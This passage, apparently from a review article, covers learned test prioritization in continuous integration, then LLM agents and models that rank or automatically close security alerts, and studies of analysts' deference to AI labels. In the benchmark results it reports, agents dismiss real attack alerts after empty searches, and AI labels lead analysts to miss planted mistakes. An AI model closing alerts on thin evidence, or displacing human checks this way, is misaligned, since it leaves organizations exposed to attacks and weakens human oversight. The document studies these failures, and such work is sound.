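The co-change model averages 0.88 over the three projects, which is impressive for a model trained without test results. Jungwirth and colleagues say that it nearly matches the model trained on failures. That is fair for BMW and Teamscale, where the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it seems overstated for GitLab. Among GitLab's 17,435 tests, the failure-trained model's score of 0.98 means that a failing test is about 350th in the order on average, while the co-change model's 0.86 means that it is about 2,440th.

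The paper's claim that the co-change model clearly outperforms the methods without learning is too strong. After correction for multiple comparisons, the model was significantly better than text matching only at GitLab, and significantly better than running recently failed tests first only at BMW. At Teamscale and GitLab, it found more failures than these two rules only when the server could run more than about 20% of the tests. A team with less time might do just as well with one of these rules, which an engineer could write in an afternoon. The evidence is stronger for the model trained on failures, which beat the recent-failures rule on all three projects.

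Much of that model's advantage at Teamscale and GitLab comes from data on how often each test has failed before. Tests that keep failing are easy to predict, and developers learn nothing new from some of them. Of the failing tests in the study, 39% had no recorded earlier failure. That share was 66% where the co-change model produced the better order. The two models therefore make somewhat different mistakes, and giving each test the higher of its two scores raised BMW's APFD from 0.96 to 0.98 but left Teamscale's at 0.93.

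The co-change model did worse than chance on 33 changes. This happened 25 times at GitLab, always because the fault was already in the shared code and unrelated to the new change. The two cases at BMW are more worrying. In both, the failing test covered a large part of the software and developers had rarely edited the test, so the model had little to learn from.

BMW's acceptance tests are like this. They check requirements, including safety requirements, that the software must meet before it goes into cars. Engineers write most of them once and rarely change them. When these tests were added to the comparison, the co-change model did significantly worse than the model trained on failures. A model that learns from what developers edit will tend to rank such tests low, although a failure in one of them could matter more than most other failures. BMW could avoid the problem by always running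 its most important acceptance tests, whatever their scores.

### Simple rules are hard to beat

Results at the software company SAP are another reason to compare models with simple rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization*, by Bagherzadeh, Kahani and Briand, reported test orders close to the best possible. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization in the Real World* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) tried that paper's approach on SAP HANA, a database system with more than 36 million lines of code. The study compared 37 ways of ordering tests on 662 test runs with at least one failure.

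The best of the 28 reinforcement learning set-ups had an APFD of 0.750. Running the tests with the longest recent times first scored 0.747, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-two of the 28 set-ups scored below 0.5, so a random order would probably have done better than they did. LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees and learns from labeled examples, scored highest at 0.815. It took about one second to train, compared with nearly nine minutes for the best reinforcement learning model.

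The longest-first rule looks good partly because APFD ignores time. It may find failures after relatively few tests, but those are the slowest tests, so a developer could still wait for hours. LightGBM's win also depends on the measure. A rule that first runs the tests covering the largest share of the changed lines had an APFD of only 0.705, but it beat LightGBM by 0.198 to 0.133 on *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first failure and so is higher when a failure comes at or near the top. A developer who wants one early warning might prefer that rule, while a team that wants to find every failure soon would choose LightGBM.

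Information about the current code change seems generally useful for predicting test failures. In *Commit-Aware Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration*, Abbondante and Canfora (2026) trained models on some Java projects and tested them on another. Their decision-tree model had median F1 scores between about 0.88 and 0.94 with features that describe the change, and almost zero without them. F1 combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures that the model predicts, and a perfect score is 1.

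The size of that drop probably depends as much on the data as on the features. The projects come from a collection of known bugs, where past results may predict less than they do in a company that tests the same software every day. The comparison also covers only four projects, because the researchers excluded a fifth as an outlier. At GitLab, by contrast, the recent-failures rule reached 0.85 without using the content of the change.

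### How much selection saves

Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, describe a model that selects user-interface tests at their company, T-Technologies. An earlier system there, which used hand-written rules and a record of which code each test runs, typically selected 40% to 50% of the tests on one key project. The learned model selects 15%, catches over 95% of test failures and cuts the time spent on tests by a factor of 5.9.

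The model learns from nightly runs, each of which tests a whole day's changes together, but it has to make predictions for single changes. If a test fails at night after 100 changes, the result alone doesn't show which change caused the failure. The reported recall suggests that the model predicts failures reasonably well despite this, though it misses up to one in twenty, which a later run has to find.

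Other researchers want to skip whole builds rather than individual tests. A *build* turns source code into a working program and usually runs its tests. Macho and Stengg (2026), in *Anticipating Future Build Results with BUILDPREDICTOR*, trained a model on 24,198 changes from 25 projects to predict whether a build would succeed, so that teams could avoid unnecessary builds. If a team skips a build because the model predicts success, no compiler or test examines the change, so the model's prediction replaces the verdict instead of just helping to prioritize checks.

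Macho and Stengg report a median correlation of 0.82 between predictions and results within a project, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. That figure comes from random splits of the data, so the model could learn from later changes and then predict earlier ones. Performance was lower when they used only information available at the time of each change, as a real team would have to. The most important features described earlier build results. A model that relies on them can do well for weeks by predicting that each build will end like the recent ones, but miss the first failure in a working project.

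Macho and Stengg also review tools designed to skip builds. One saves a median of 30% of builds. In a later version, the median share of failing builds wrongly skipped fell to 0%, so the tool skipped no failing builds in at least half of the projects. It could still have skipped many in the others.

### When the same test passes and fails

Many real tests, unlike those discussed so far, are not deterministic. A *flaky test* can pass and then fail on the same code. It may depend on a website that is sometimes slow, on random numbers, or on the order in which two processes finish. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports that tests at SAP were often flaky because they relied on external data.

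Flakiness can account for most of the test failures that developers see. Jungwirth and colleagues examined 1,065 test failures from 50 months of work on JabRef, an open-source reference manager, and found that over 90% were flaky. They also cite a figure from Google, where flaky tests caused up to 84% of test changes from passing to failing.

A little flakiness per test is enough to cause this. Suppose a suite contains 100 tests, and each independently fails 1% of the time even when the code is correct. About 63% of harmless changes will then have at least one failure. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and ignore the failure if the second run passes. That cuts false alarms to about 1% of harmless changes, but it also misses some real bugs. If a bug makes a test fail half the time, a single run catches it 50% of the time, while requiring two failures in a row catches it only 25% of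 the time.

Flaky results also damage the ranking model. A model trained on past failures learns to rank a test higher each time it fails, even if the failure was flaky, so it may put the flakiest tests at the top. If the evaluation data also contains flaky failures, this order will receive a high APFD for finding them early, even though it would lead developers to investigate problems that don't exist.

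Jungwirth and colleagues measured part of this damage by deliberately reversing some of the training labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the model trained on failures was significantly worse on all three projects. The co-change model lost little at that level, and at BMW and Teamscale it outperformed the failure-trained model when more than 10% of labels were wrong. Random errors only roughly imitate flaky tests, which tend to be the same ones each time. Still, the experiment suggests that a team training on raw results would score below the 0.93 to 0.98 in the table, because those scores come from failures that the researchers had confirmed with extra runs.

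Cleaning the data takes work, but with clean data, the model trained on failures caught up with the co-change model after five weeks of results at BMW and Teamscale, and after one week at GitLab. Since the co-change model takes less than a day to set up, a team could start with it while collecting reliable test results.

A model can also predict which tests are flaky. The SAP study used the names in the test code to do this, and its best version reached an F1 score of 0.99 on one of the company's data sets. But the study found the predictions of limited practical use, because they don't tell developers what to fix. Such a model could do harm if developers used it to dismiss failures, since a flaky test can still reveal a real bug.

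Jungwirth and colleagues make a suggestion with a similar risk. If a test fails although their model rated it irrelevant to the change, they take the failure as a likely sign of flakiness. This is a sensible reason to rerun the test but not to ignore the failure, because the model's prediction would then override the test result in exactly the cases where the prediction was wrong. A surprising failure may well come from an indirect connection in the code that the model failed to learn, as happened with one of the changes at Teamscale.

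### Running the full suite later

The main safeguard for test selection is to run all the tests later. T-Technologies does so at night for large projects, and Jungwirth and colleagues suggest running the full suite at weekends. The tests that the model skipped then still give a verdict, so selection becomes a form of ordering with a long delay, provided that somebody investigates the failures. The full run also shows the team which failures the model's selection missed.

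A nightly full run adds little computing compared with what test selection saves. The largest projects at T-Technologies receive up to 100 changes a day, which would require 100 complete runs if each change were tested in full. The selected tests take about a sixth of the time, so running them for every change uses as much computing as about 17 complete runs. The nightly full run brings the total to about 18.

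The larger loss is developers' time. When a test fails in the nightly run, any of the day's 100 changes could be responsible. The standard way to find the faulty change is to test the code as it stood halfway through the day, see whether the fault was already there, and keep halving the remaining changes. This takes about seven steps for 100 changes and nine for the 500 in a working week. A flaky test can send the search into the wrong half by passing accidentally. Meanwhile, colleagues have been building on the faulty code, and the developer who wrote it has moved on to something else.

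The later full run protects users only if it finishes before the software ships. Facebook ran its exhaustive tests before production, so a mistake in the selection delayed the company but didn't expose users to faulty code. If a team releases software every day but runs its full suite only at the weekend, a fault that the model's selection misses on a weekday reaches customers, even though the full suite includes a test that would have caught it.

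## Security alert triage: ranking, closing and missed attacks

A software team that skips tests on weekdays can run them all at the weekend to see what it missed, but a security team usually can't do the same with the alerts it skips. Some security teams nevertheless now let models close alerts that look harmless, as well as rank them.

### From detection rule to verdict

A *security operations center*, or SOC, is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Much of its work begins with *detection rules*, patterns that a program compares with each login, program start or file change. One rule in SigmaHQ, a public collection, fires when someone runs the Windows tool certutil with the "encode" option, which an intruder can use to turn a stolen file into ordinary text before sending it out. The rule has medium severity, and according to its description, legitimate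 use will cause some false alarms.

Suppose the rule fires on an accountant's laptop. The alert goes to a central system that collects alerts from all the company's security products, drops duplicates and adds context, such as whose laptop it is and which other alerts it has raised that day. The alert then gets a score, which may come from a model or simply from the rule's severity, and joins the queue. A first-line analyst opens it, looks for an innocent explanation, and closes the alert if there is one. Otherwise, a more experienced colleague investigates further.

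A mistaken escalation wastes some of a colleague's time. A mistaken closure can be much worse, because analysts may never look at the alert again. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how Sophos, a company that monitors its customers' networks, handles alerts. An alert that its analysts don't add to an investigation immediately gets the label "benign".

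Real attacks can be much rarer than the 20 in 10,000 of the earlier example. Yang and colleagues measured one large center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% of them, or 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a modern case of Axelsson's base-rate problem. With attacks that rare, the 99% detector described earlier would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

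Another 49% of the center's alerts were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. The accountant, for example, may encode files every month because a client's system requires it. The detection rule correctly flags this, and only someone who knows about the client can tell that the alert is harmless.

### Filtering before the queue

A center can filter alerts as well as rank them. *Filtering* shortens the queue by removing alerts before analysts see them, while ranking only changes their order. An analyst with spare time can read further down a ranked queue but can't open an alert that was filtered out.

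The simplest filter is an exception in a detection rule. One SigmaHQ rule flags programs that read the memory of LSASS, the part of Windows that handles logins, because intruders steal passwords that way. In November 2021 a maintainer added a standard Windows program, taskhostw.exe, to the rule's exceptions after it caused false alarms. The change was one line long, and the rule has no note of when to reconsider the exception.

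Such exceptions accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to the SigmaHQ rules and found that maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. People add an exception when a rule is noisy, but removing it later requires finding out why it was added and whether anything still depends on it, and nobody is responsible for doing that.

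Maintainers also don't seem to review the riskiest exceptions first. About a quarter of the attack techniques in the collection have only one rule to detect them, yet exceptions in those rules lasted as long as exceptions in other rules. An attacker could abuse 64.1% of the exceptions for particular file paths just by choosing the right file name. The study covers a public collection, and a company may prune its own copy more carefully or add many more exceptions to it.

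Learned filters can remove far more alerts at once. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system, already in use with customers, that groups alerts by the commands that triggered them. It removes 82% of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious ones. Ranking is still necessary because the company with 10,000 alerts a day would have about 1,800 harmless ones left, and its analysts can inspect only 500.

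### Ranking with hand-written rules

*Risk-based alerting*, a popular way to rank alerts without machine learning, adds up the risk from related alerts. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic each mean little alone, but all three on one computer within a day suggest malware. In its usual form, the method notifies analysts about a computer or user only when the total passes a threshold.

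In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a ranking and tested it on eight sets of alerts. Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.5.

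They tested five hypotheses about what makes an alert risky, separately and together:

| Hypothesis | An alert scores higher when | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | its detection rule has a higher severity level | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | the same machine raises many alerts at about the same time | 0.81 |
| Variety | the same machine sets off several different rules within about an hour | 0.87 |
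| Rarity | few alerts of its type occur around that day | 0.48 |
| Irregularity | alerts of its type don't recur on a schedule | 0.57 |
| All five combined | its weighted average score is higher | 0.92 |

Ranking by rarity does badly partly because an attack can set off so many alerts that they are no longer rare. Ranking by variety does best, probably because an attack with several steps tends to trigger several rules, while a misconfigured program usually triggers the same rule repeatedly.

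One minus the AUROC is the share of harmless alerts that rank, on average, above an attack alert. With 10,000 alerts a day, about 800 harmless alerts would rank above an attack alert on average under the combined ranking (AUROC 0.92), compared with about 2,800 under severity alone (0.72).

However, a team can't tell from the AUROC how many attacks it will find. A ranking with 18 of the 20 attacks at the top and two at the bottom would have an AUROC of about 0.9, and so would a ranking with all 20 near place 1,000. With 500 inspections, the analysts would find 18 attacks using the first ranking and none using the second.

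Uetz and colleagues therefore also give results for a center that can read only a tenth of its alerts. One set had 44 attack alerts among 9,186. The combined ranking put 43 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity put an average of about 29 there. In another set, with 51 attack alerts among 1,819, the combined ranking put 50 in the top tenth and ranking by severity put about 8 there.

A center can use this score without training on its own alerts. People wrote the five formulas, which use little more than each alert's time, machine, type and severity. The researchers fitted the weights by trying 1,001 combinations, but they scored each set of alerts with the average of the best weights for the other seven. A center could copy those weights and start ranking the same day. An ordinary desktop computer can score over 400 alerts a second.

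The weakness is that the scores that achieve 0.92 aren't ready when an alert arrives, because the formulas use alerts from both before and after it. With an hour-long window, the wait is 30 minutes. When Uetz and colleagues limited the formulas to earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75. They call this drop manageable, but it removes nearly all of the advantage over severity. A center could rank alerts immediately and again half an hour later, although a fast intruder would benefit from the delay.

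The test data also differ from a working center's queue. Only one of the eight sets contains ordinary activity from a real company, though the ranking did very well on that one. The share of attack alerts in the sets ranges from about 0.5% to 98%, far above the 0.01% in Yang and colleagues' center.

### A learned ranking that lost to counting

A learned ranking can do much worse than a simple rule, even though it should be able to use the same clues and find others that nobody thought to write down. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small language model trained for security work on nearly 1.6 million alerts from six simulated company networks. The test combined alerts that shared a machine, a detection rule and a five-minute period into 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 matched a recorded attack.

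If analysts reviewed about a quarter of the groups each hour, they would see 6.0% of the attack groups using the model's ranking and 42.4% using a ranking by number of alerts. They would see about 25% if they picked groups at random, so the model's ranking would be much worse than random selection.

Mayoral-Vilches attributes the failure to the model's limited information, which was little more than the name of the detection rule and a rough range for the number of alerts. The 47,064 groups therefore had only 181 different descriptions, and groups with the same description got the same score. Larger models did hardly better with these descriptions, and the best result was 8.1%. This shows that a model with general security knowledge can't make up for missing information about what is happening on the network, but it doesn't show that learned rankings are bad in general.

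Missing most of the attack groups is also less serious than missing most attacks, since one alert can be enough to make an analyst suspicious. The model that found 8.1% of the attack groups still found at least one group from 30 of the 48 attack stages.

Counting alerts doesn't always rank them well either. In Uetz and colleagues' tests, counting over one minute ranked alerts almost perfectly on one data set from the same source. On a data set from another simulated network, its AUROC was 0.33, which is worse than chance. A count helps with attacks that raise many alerts, but an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password may raise only one.

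### Language models that close alerts

Besides scoring an alert, an *agent* (a language model that can use tools) can search the company's records for an explanation, as an analyst would, and then give a verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well agents do this. It replays four days of recorded activity on a simulated company network, including an attack. The agent receives one alert, searches the records around it, and dismisses or escalates the alert. The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

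They tried five standard designs. The simplest makes up to three searches, then answers. A step-by-step design uses the result of each search to choose the next, and a voting design runs that procedure three times and takes the majority verdict. The other two review their own verdicts, one by critiquing them and the other by generating and answering questions to check them. All five used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

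The simplest design had the best balance of missed attacks and false alarms, and it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The design with checking questions dismissed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

Many of the mistakes followed empty searches. The step-by-step design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong name or hour.

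This habit would be hard to notice in a real center. Across the five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after investigations that found nothing, and 211 of those dismissals (about 18%) missed an attack. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, almost every such dismissal would be correct even if the agents missed the same share of attacks, so a manager who checked a few hundred closed alerts would probably find no mistakes.

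Asking the agent to review its own work made the results worse. The self-criticizing design changed 16 wrong verdicts and 79 correct ones. It mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. The design with checking questions corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, mostly by dismissing alerts it had been about to escalate. Such reviews often reinterpret the same evidence, so the agent has little new reason to change its verdict.

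The agents made different mistakes. For 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88.4%), at least one of the five chose to escalate. A center that ran all five and sent analysts every alert that any of them escalated would miss far fewer attacks than one using the best single design. It would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts and run five investigations per alert. The payment desk follows the same principle when it acts on the strictest verdict.

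*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) builds that principle into a system. Separate agents check for specific suspicious behaviors, such as logins from two distant places within an impossibly short time, and the alert goes to an analyst if any agent escalates it. On alerts from real companies, the reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds, which is still quick for an investigation.

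### Requiring more evidence to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid the failures they had found. An investigating agent plans the searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge gives the final verdict or asks for more searches. To close an alert, the judge needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. An empty search counts as a gap unless it helps to establish an innocent explanation.

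With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the minimum of 18%, the share that came from the attack. Of the 230 alerts it escalated, 12 were harmless.

This is a large improvement, and it would still be valuable at a lower base rate. If the same error rates held for the company with 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks a day, AIDA would send analysts about 137 alerts, of which 19 would be attacks. The good ranking model in the earlier example found 16 attacks in 500 inspections. In a center with 100,000 alerts and 10 attacks a day, though, the same rates would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms.

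Most of the reduction in missed attacks seems to come from better searching rather than from the argument between agents. The judge correctly overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone found 50, as many as the full system. It raised five false alarms to the full system's one, but processed less than a fifth as much text. A center with a limited budget might reasonably start with the investigator alone.

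AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. In the smaller test, it did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, it found only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

The 3.1% figure is weak evidence about the most dangerous attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan. In these scans, the attacker looks for hidden pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. AIDA caught 217 of the 220. It caught only one of the other five, missing all three alerts from a scan for other network services and one of the two from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to give a meaningful rate, but an attacker gaining higher privileges is a much more urgent problem than another website scan.

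Three of AIDA's seven misses were alerts whose log entries differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. To tell them apart, the agent would have needed information from outside the log entries, such as a record of planned maintenance.

The amount of scanning may also help explain why counting beat the language model in Mayoral-Vilches's test, which used recordings from the same family. A website scan produces a long run of failed requests that look ordinary individually but stand out in a count.

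A second test used a recording with more varied activity, including password cracking and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack, and AIDA missed one of those. The investigator had searched for a web address that appeared only once, so it found nothing except the original alert. The challenger and the judge both accepted its conclusion without noticing that the search was incomplete.

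Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review for high-impact decisions. But in their test, an alert goes no further once the model dismisses it, so the model gives the verdict on more than four-fifths of the alerts. This removes a real safeguard if analysts would otherwise have read every alert carefully, but if nobody would have opened most of them, a search before closing is better than leaving them unopened.

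The agent costs about 11 cents an alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for 10,000 alerts. That is much less than analysts' time costs, but far more than running a formula on a desktop computer. A center could use risk-based alerting to decide which alerts the agent investigates first.

### Evidence from working centers

Simulated networks are useful because researchers know which alerts came from the attack, but simulations can't reproduce all the odd habits of a real company. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, from a search that covered 2015 to 2026. Only a small subset had evidence from production systems or real security operations centers. The rest relied on public test data, simulations or weaker evidence.

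DeepCASE, one of the field-tested systems, uses a neural network to find alerts that belong together and then groups similar sequences into clusters. An analyst labels a cluster, and the program can apply that label to later sequences that resemble it. The analyst still gives the original verdict, but the model determines which other alerts it covers. This can save a lot of repeated work, such as when a backup program sets off the same three alerts every night. But one mistaken label, or one attack that looks enough like the backup, can lead to many wrong closures.

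AACT, the Sophos system, gives the model more authority. If the model scores an alert low enough, the system closes it before an analyst sees it. The model learns from analysts' past decisions to predict whether they would add a new alert to an investigation. Many of its features describe how analysts recently treated similar alerts, such as those from the same user account or detection rule. If analysts have just confirmed that someone has taken over an account, the next alert from that account should score higher. The system also uses long-term trends, because an alert that is routine at one customer may be alarming at another.

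Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts from customers and closed 61% of them automatically, leaving analysts 390 of every 1,000 to read. Few other systems have results from so many real alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, which normally means the share of alerts worth investigating that the system wrongly closed.

The rate is low, but it probably represents many alerts. Analysts had investigated about 13% of the alerts in the data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop the system. If the live alerts were similar, a rate of 1.36% would mean more than 5,000 wrongly closed alerts in six months, or about 30 a day across all customers. Many of these would not be missed attacks, because analysts would often have seen another alert from the same incident. Each investigation in the development data contained about five alerts on average.

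The more basic limitation is that the system learns to copy analysts. If they routinely dismiss some kind of attack, the model learns to dismiss it too, and its verdict counts as correct because it matches theirs. The model could also end up with too little recent data to detect changes in the alerts it closes most often, because analysts stop giving new verdicts on a type of alert once the model closes nearly all of them.

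### How analysts use language models and keep the verdict

Many practitioners prefer to use language models for tasks other than giving the verdict. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers, including analysts, engineers and managers, from 17 organizations. All had experience with language models. Most valued the models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority did not want them making central security decisions. For triage, a majority clearly preferred assistance to automation.

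In practice, the model helps an analyst understand an alert. One interviewee who had to read the log of an unfamiliar Cisco network device gave a model the log and the device's manual, and found that this helped a lot. Others use models to turn plain-English questions into database queries. Thurner and colleagues also cite a study by Singh and colleagues of analysts at a managed security provider, in which 31% of the questions to a language model were about understanding commands. For the certutil alert, an analyst might ask the model what the "encode" option does, then ask the accountant why it was necessary.

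This division of labor makes sense because models often lack information about the particular company. One manager's model kept flagging backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. An analyst who knew the backup schedule could dismiss those alerts quickly. Some interviewees blamed their own centers more than the models, because the company's systems were too poorly connected to give a model the information it needed.

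Analysts disagreed about how much to automate. One thought automatic responses were too risky. Another argued that waiting could be worse than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is a good argument for letting a model lock accounts, at least where a short interruption does little harm. It doesn't justify letting the model close alerts, because nobody complains when it wrongly closes one.

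The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it already used a language model to automate parts of its response to attacks, including the triage of alerts about logins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in time. Such alerts are a sensible place to start because the question is narrow and the relevant records are usually easy to find.

The interviews record opinions, mostly from Western Europeans who had volunteered to talk about language models, so they can't show how often the models are right. The usual complaint in security operations is that false alarms waste analysts' time. But as the practitioners interviewed hand more work to language models, they worry more about missed attacks, because people may come to rely on the model's answer and stop looking for themselves.

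## Whether the person still decides

In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, security workers worried that analysts might have the final say but stop using it. An analyst with a ranked queue sees only the alerts the model selected, in the order it ranked them, and often with its assessment attached. One way to test whether the analyst still decides is to change the model's assessment, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the analyst's verdict changes.

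### Deference to the label

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Errors of omission are the bigger worry in alert triage.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly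 and very experienced ones 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the correct ones presumably helped. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong on 30% of cases.

Other studies find much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an estimated 18.2% of the general public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 8.3% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task like their real work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong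 AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, an AI agent that sorts such reports. Each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group saw them in random order and was not told about AI. Another group saw the emails the agent had classified as malicious before the others, with the agent's verdicts and explanations. A "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

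The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and substituting a plausible explanation. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have labeled harmless. Analysts who saw the false label missed that email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

The label seems to have made analysts more willing to call any email harmless, more than it made them worse at telling the two kinds apart. They passed 86% of harmless emails that were correctly labeled "harmless", while the control group passed 65%. Analysts' d′, a standard measure of how well people separate two categories, is about 1.2 with the labels and 1.3 without them.

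"Malicious" labels had less effect. Analysts accepted a false one 54% of the time, while the control group wrongly judged the same emails malicious 48% of the time. Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But the trial's results show that analysts would catch some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly labeled 20 malicious emails as harmless and nobody read them, all 20 would get through. If analysts read them with the labels attached, about 9 would get through, and at the control group's miss rate, only about 3 would. The analysts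 would also have to read all the harmless emails, and without labels they would raise false alarms on about a third of them. A company could reasonably decide that this is too much work, but that wouldn't mean the analysts have little to contribute.

### Fact-checkers who trusted the AI too little

People can also give a model too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this with an online fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance to win $20 more.

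The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants knew the estimates were calibrated.

Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. But they would have done better by following the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response to the AI.

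Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, and they searched less often. Yet they still trusted its answer too little. Both can happen because how much evidence people gather is separate from how much weight they give it.

Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Because of this estimate, a person searches less than they otherwise would, and finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false. The odds that it is true are now 4 to 3, a chance of 57%, so "true" is still the better answer. But if the person treats the evidence as six times as likely to appear if the statement is false, they get odds of 4 to 6 and overrule the AI by answering "false".

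Overconfidence of this kind seems to explain most of the under-response. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. The loss of effort also did little harm overall, although it made people's own evidence somewhat worse on statements the AI rated as probably false. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis.

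Experts may make different mistakes. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Professionals may know their own abilities well and still distrust outside advice.

These findings are more compatible with automation bias than they appear. Studies of automation bias often count only the cases in which the machine was wrong. People who copied a machine that is right 95% of the time would repeat all its mistakes, but they could still be right more often than they would be alone. To show that people rely on a machine too much, a study also has to count the cases in which the machine was right.

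In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's labels were right on about 83% of emails across the whole queue, and the control group on about 68%. Always copying the agent would have been right on 92%, even with the planted mistakes. So analysts followed some bad labels but still relied on the agent less than would have been best for accuracy. The three results keep the same order if a malicious email counts four times as much as a harmless one, as in the trial's scoring.

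The analysts with labels also caught roughly 81% of malicious emails, compared with 82% for the control group, but they were more likely to miss the ones that the agent had missed. Labels can therefore weaken a human check even when they improve average performance, because the person was added to catch the model's mistakes and now tends to make mistakes on the same emails.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work. Another 2,000 participants each judged eight statements under each arrangement. The table also shows results for the AI alone for comparison.

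| Who classified the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a rough estimate that had only three possible values | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, with its estimate | 74.9% |

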